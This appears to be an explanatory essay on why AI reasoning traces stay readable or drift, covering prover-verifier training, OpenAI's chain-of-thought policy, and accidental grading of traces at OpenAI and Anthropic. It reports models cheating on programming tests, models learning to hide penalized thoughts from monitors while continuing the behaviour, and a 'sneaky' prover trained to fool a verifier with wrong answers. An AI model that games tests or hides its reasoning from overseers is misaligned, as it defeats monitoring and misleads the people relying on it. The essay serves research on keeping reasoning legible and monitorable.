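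The study measured whether a complete trace was present, not how it read. To test whether rewarding a polished answer also changes the style of the trace, researchers would need to keep thinking enabled, reward only the answer's polish, and have readers compare traces from before and after training. Repeating the run with the trace's tokens excluded from the update would show how much of any change came through the weights that the trace and answer share.

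### What legible solutions cost in accuracy

A developer who wants readable reasoning could reward it directly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied the drawbacks of this approach in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), shortly before the company released o1. Their models wrote each solution to a school mathematics problem as a single text, with no marker between the working and the answer, so any reward for clarity applied to the reasoning too.

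In one experiment, researchers started with a GPT-4-family model lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text, including proofs and derivations written by people. When they rewarded the model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions got longer and it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

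The team also gave paid human judges 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was right. The judges were reliable on the starting model's solutions, but they were slower and made more mistakes on the trained model's, especially for problems that the model often got wrong. Length probably contributed, since a longer solution is harder to check in 45 seconds, but it can't explain why the text stopped making sense.

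To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained the large model in a helpful role, where it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" role, where it earned rewards for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. They retrained the verifier each round on a mix that included the latest sneaky solutions, so it became harder to fool.

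The most effective reward first subtracts the average verifier score for the batch of attempts at a problem from each attempt's score, to give V′. In the helpful role, the reward is then

- V′ if the solution is correct and V′ is above zero
- −V′ if the solution is wrong and V′ is above zero
- −1 if V′ is zero or below

Suppose four attempts have V′ values of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and only the attempts at 2 and −1 are correct. The rewards are 2, −1, −1 and −1. The correct solution that the verifier rated poorly gets the same reward as the wrong ones. Methods that work but that a small model can't follow will therefore tend to disappear, which is one way rewarding legibility could reduce accuracy.

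By the end of this training, human judges could check the helpful solutions about as well as those of the starting model. Accuracy was substantially higher than at the start, but lower than the model reached when it was trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall in accuracy a legibility tax.

The size of the verifier mattered too. The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the large model's computing power. A verifier with a ten-thousandth led to weak and poorly legible solutions, and one as large as the solver led to strong but poorly legible ones. The researchers warn that the method might have worked with very small and very large verifiers under better settings. Still, the results suggest that a capable grader may not notice when a solution is too hard for weaker readers to follow.

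The tax applies when one text has to serve as both working and explanation. Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the chain of thought from the proof of correctness. DeepSeek follows much the same principle by scoring helpfulness only on the answer. This lets a model write the trace for its own use and the answer for readers, but the trace's readability then depends on other parts of training.

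### OpenAI's policy and its exceptions

OpenAI recommends against applying strong optimization pressure directly to the traces of its most capable kind of model in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). Developers avoid penalizing a trace's contents mainly because a model can learn to leave out the penalized thoughts while continuing the behavior. For companies that want to show users a presentable version, OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarize or clean up the trace. Under this policy, training does not directly reward the model for keeping its raw trace tidy.

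OpenAI's post includes two traces of models cheating on tests in programming tasks, one from a model trained without such a penalty and one from a model trained with it. In the first, the model explains its plan in full sentences. The second is mostly clipped notes, including the odd instruction "Depurate differently". A single pair can't show that the penalty changed the style, but there is no reason to expect a penalty on content to make the writing clearer.

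The recommendation also leaves room for trace supervision without a grader, such as the SFT that Schoen describes in o3's safety training.

Graders have also sometimes seen traces by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes an OpenAI report that the models grading transcripts could see the traces in some of the RL training for recent models. Redwood, which had previously praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of optimization, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. That analysis concerns whether the traces remained useful for monitoring, so it doesn't settle whether they became easier or harder to read.

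### What Anthropic has said about Claude's traces

In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic explains that it did not apply its standard character training, which shapes Claude's personality, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's visible trace. It wanted to give the model as much freedom as possible to reach the answer, even if some of its thoughts were wrong or half-baked. As a result, users might find the trace "more detached and less personal-sounding" than Claude's normal responses.

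This is useful evidence about spillover. The same weights produced the answers and the traces, and Anthropic had trained a personality into the answers, yet the traces still sounded noticeably different. If everything in an answer's style passed freely into the trace, the difference should have been smaller. But the post doesn't report how impersonal the traces would have been without the character training, so some of Claude's manner may have carried over. It also covers only one kind of training and doesn't rule out other rewards on the trace.

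Redwood Research describes two incidents besides the error that exposed some of Mythos's traces to the reward function. The Opus 4 incident seems to have happened because Anthropic had not made avoiding such exposure a clear priority. In the Opus 4.6 incident, a technical error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. According to a passage quoted by a reader of Redwood's post, the larger Mythos error occurred in office work, tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics problems.

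Redwood thinks Anthropic could have caught the larger error in a few hours by checking 100 random samples of what the reward function received. It also describes an automatic test in which a developer changes only the trace in a transcript and runs the grader again. If the score moves by more than its usual random variation, the trace is affecting the grade. If developers published the results, outsiders could also see which rewards count as trace supervision.

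Showing the trace to a grader doesn't have a predictable effect on the trace's style. A grader that checks whether a spreadsheet is correct might ignore a messy trace. Another might give a lower score because the messy text makes the response look careless, and the model would then learn to write neater traces even though nobody asked for them.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that these accidents are not the main way training has shaped Claude's traces. He thinks Claude doesn't strongly distinguish its thinking from its output and sometimes reasons in the output, where graders judge it. If so, habits learned from those grades could carry over into the trace. Greenblatt is mainly concerned with how much of its reasoning Claude writes down, but the same mechanism could pass on a tidy style. He also suspects that, before RL, Claude was trained on some example traces that contained little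 visible reasoning.

### Why Claude's traces are easy to read

In Jose's tests, the Claude models were the only reasoning models that never produced unreadable passages. Researchers disagree about why. If traces stay readable by default, o3 is an unusual case, but if they don't, readable traces suggest that something in training kept them readable.

Schoen takes the second view. He expects outcome-based RL to cause at least some semantic drift unless developers counteract it. He also expects rewards for brevity to compress the language. When a model's traces are in the same helpful, well-mannered English as its answers, he suspects that training has put pressure on the traces, either directly or through spillover. He guesses that this is true of every Claude model so far, so he doesn't accept Claude as evidence that readable traces are natural.

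According to nostalgebraist, o3 is the model that needs explaining. He finds traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other families much closer to ordinary English, even though some of these models are more capable than o3 and have probably had more RL. He suggests that they may simply have started RL with a good style and kept it.

1a3orn similarly thinks that mid-training largely sets the style of a trace. The evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, which was trained with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. Its traces get terser as they go on, dropping verbs and even spaces. Much of this shorthand doesn't save tokens, though it could look like the start of a compressed private language. In one puzzle about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. A passage with such abbreviations took 92 tokens, compared with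 89 when written out in full.

A language that RL had invented to save tokens should do better than that, so 1a3orn concludes that the model is imitating the way people write hurried notes. Some of the Chinese in such traces supports this, because it contains wrong characters that are pronounced the same as the right ones, a mistake people make when typing by sound. Models don't type, so they must have learned these mistakes from human text.

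This is good evidence about where the shorthand came from, but weaker evidence about why the model used it. The length penalty could have pushed the model to write briefly, and the model could have learned from pretraining what brief writing looks like.

The two sides also use terms that overlap. When a developer fine-tunes a model on selected traces before RL, this counts as good starting data for the RL that follows, but it is also direct pressure on the trace. What they really disagree about is whether a readable style survives a lot of outcome-based RL when nothing else maintains it. The models with the best-known histories give only partial answers:

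| Model | Known training on the trace | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | A reward for the tags | Often poor, with some language mixing |
| R1 | Rewritten and filtered examples, a language reward, a safety reward | Mostly good |
| o3 before safety training | Not public | Poor, with shorthand and drifting vocabulary |
| o3 as released | SFT on traces during safety training | Poor, with long loops added |

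R1-Zero fits Schoen's account, because nothing in its rewards protected readability and DeepSeek found the traces hard to read. It fits nostalgebraist's account nearly as well, because it had no example traces to give it the good start he has in mind. He also considers R1-Zero's traces much more readable than o3's, which suggests that outcome rewards alone don't determine how far the language deteriorates.

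R1 is more informative, because some of its output was still chaotic after the cold start and the first RL stage. The cold start's effect on readability therefore didn't fully last, even with the language reward. However, the cold start used only a few thousand examples, and a larger set might have had a more lasting effect. Schoen points out that R1's readability isn't evidence against his view, since DeepSeek worked to restore it after R1-Zero's outputs proved hard to read.

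The spread of odd vocabulary in o3 during capabilities RL supports Schoen's claim about drift, since it can't all have come from the starting data. But if the later SFT on traces added the loops, pressure can also make a trace less readable, so a readable trace is weaker evidence that the developer applied pressure.

Schoen also cites Kirchner and colleagues. Their model started out writing mathematics the way people do, but training that rewarded only correctness made its solutions unintelligible. This is the clearest experimental evidence that starting with readable writing doesn't always keep a model's solutions readable. But the model's starting point was quite different from that of current models, since it had no earlier training on long reasoning traces. The team also trained it on easy problems until its solutions ran into the length limit.

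One of nostalgebraist's objections is that Schoen's position is compatible with almost any observation. Schoen can treat unreadable traces as the default and attribute readable ones to steps the developer hasn't disclosed. This is a good objection for closed models such as Gemini and Grok, whose training on traces is largely unknown. Schoen answers that such models shouldn't count as evidence for either side. That seems right, but it leaves few models to use as evidence.

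For Claude, the two explanations may both be correct. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it directly rewarded traces during RL in its earlier models and stopped with Claude 4.5, but that later models still learned from the earlier models' traces before RL began. He sees this as support for the explanation that credits good starting data, since the traces stayed readable after the direct rewards stopped. Schoen sees traces that have always been under pressure, at first from rewards and then because later models learned from earlier models' traces. On this account, the later models had a good start because Anthropic had trained on the traces of the earlier ones.

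The accidental exposures make the later models a less clean test. nostalgebraist doubts the exposures made the traces much more readable, because the graders received the traces without instructions about what to do with them. Comparing raw traces from before and after Anthropic stopped rewarding them directly would help, but outsiders can't do this on any scale because Anthropic has returned summaries of the thinking since the Claude 4 models.

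Researchers could learn more by fine-tuning one copy of an open base model on readable traces and another on messy ones, then giving both the same long run of RL with rewards only for correct results. If the first copy's traces stayed readable throughout, starting data could explain Claude's readable traces without any continuing pressure for readability. If both copies' traces became harder to read, Schoen would have good reason to suspect that developers with readable traces had done something to keep them that way.
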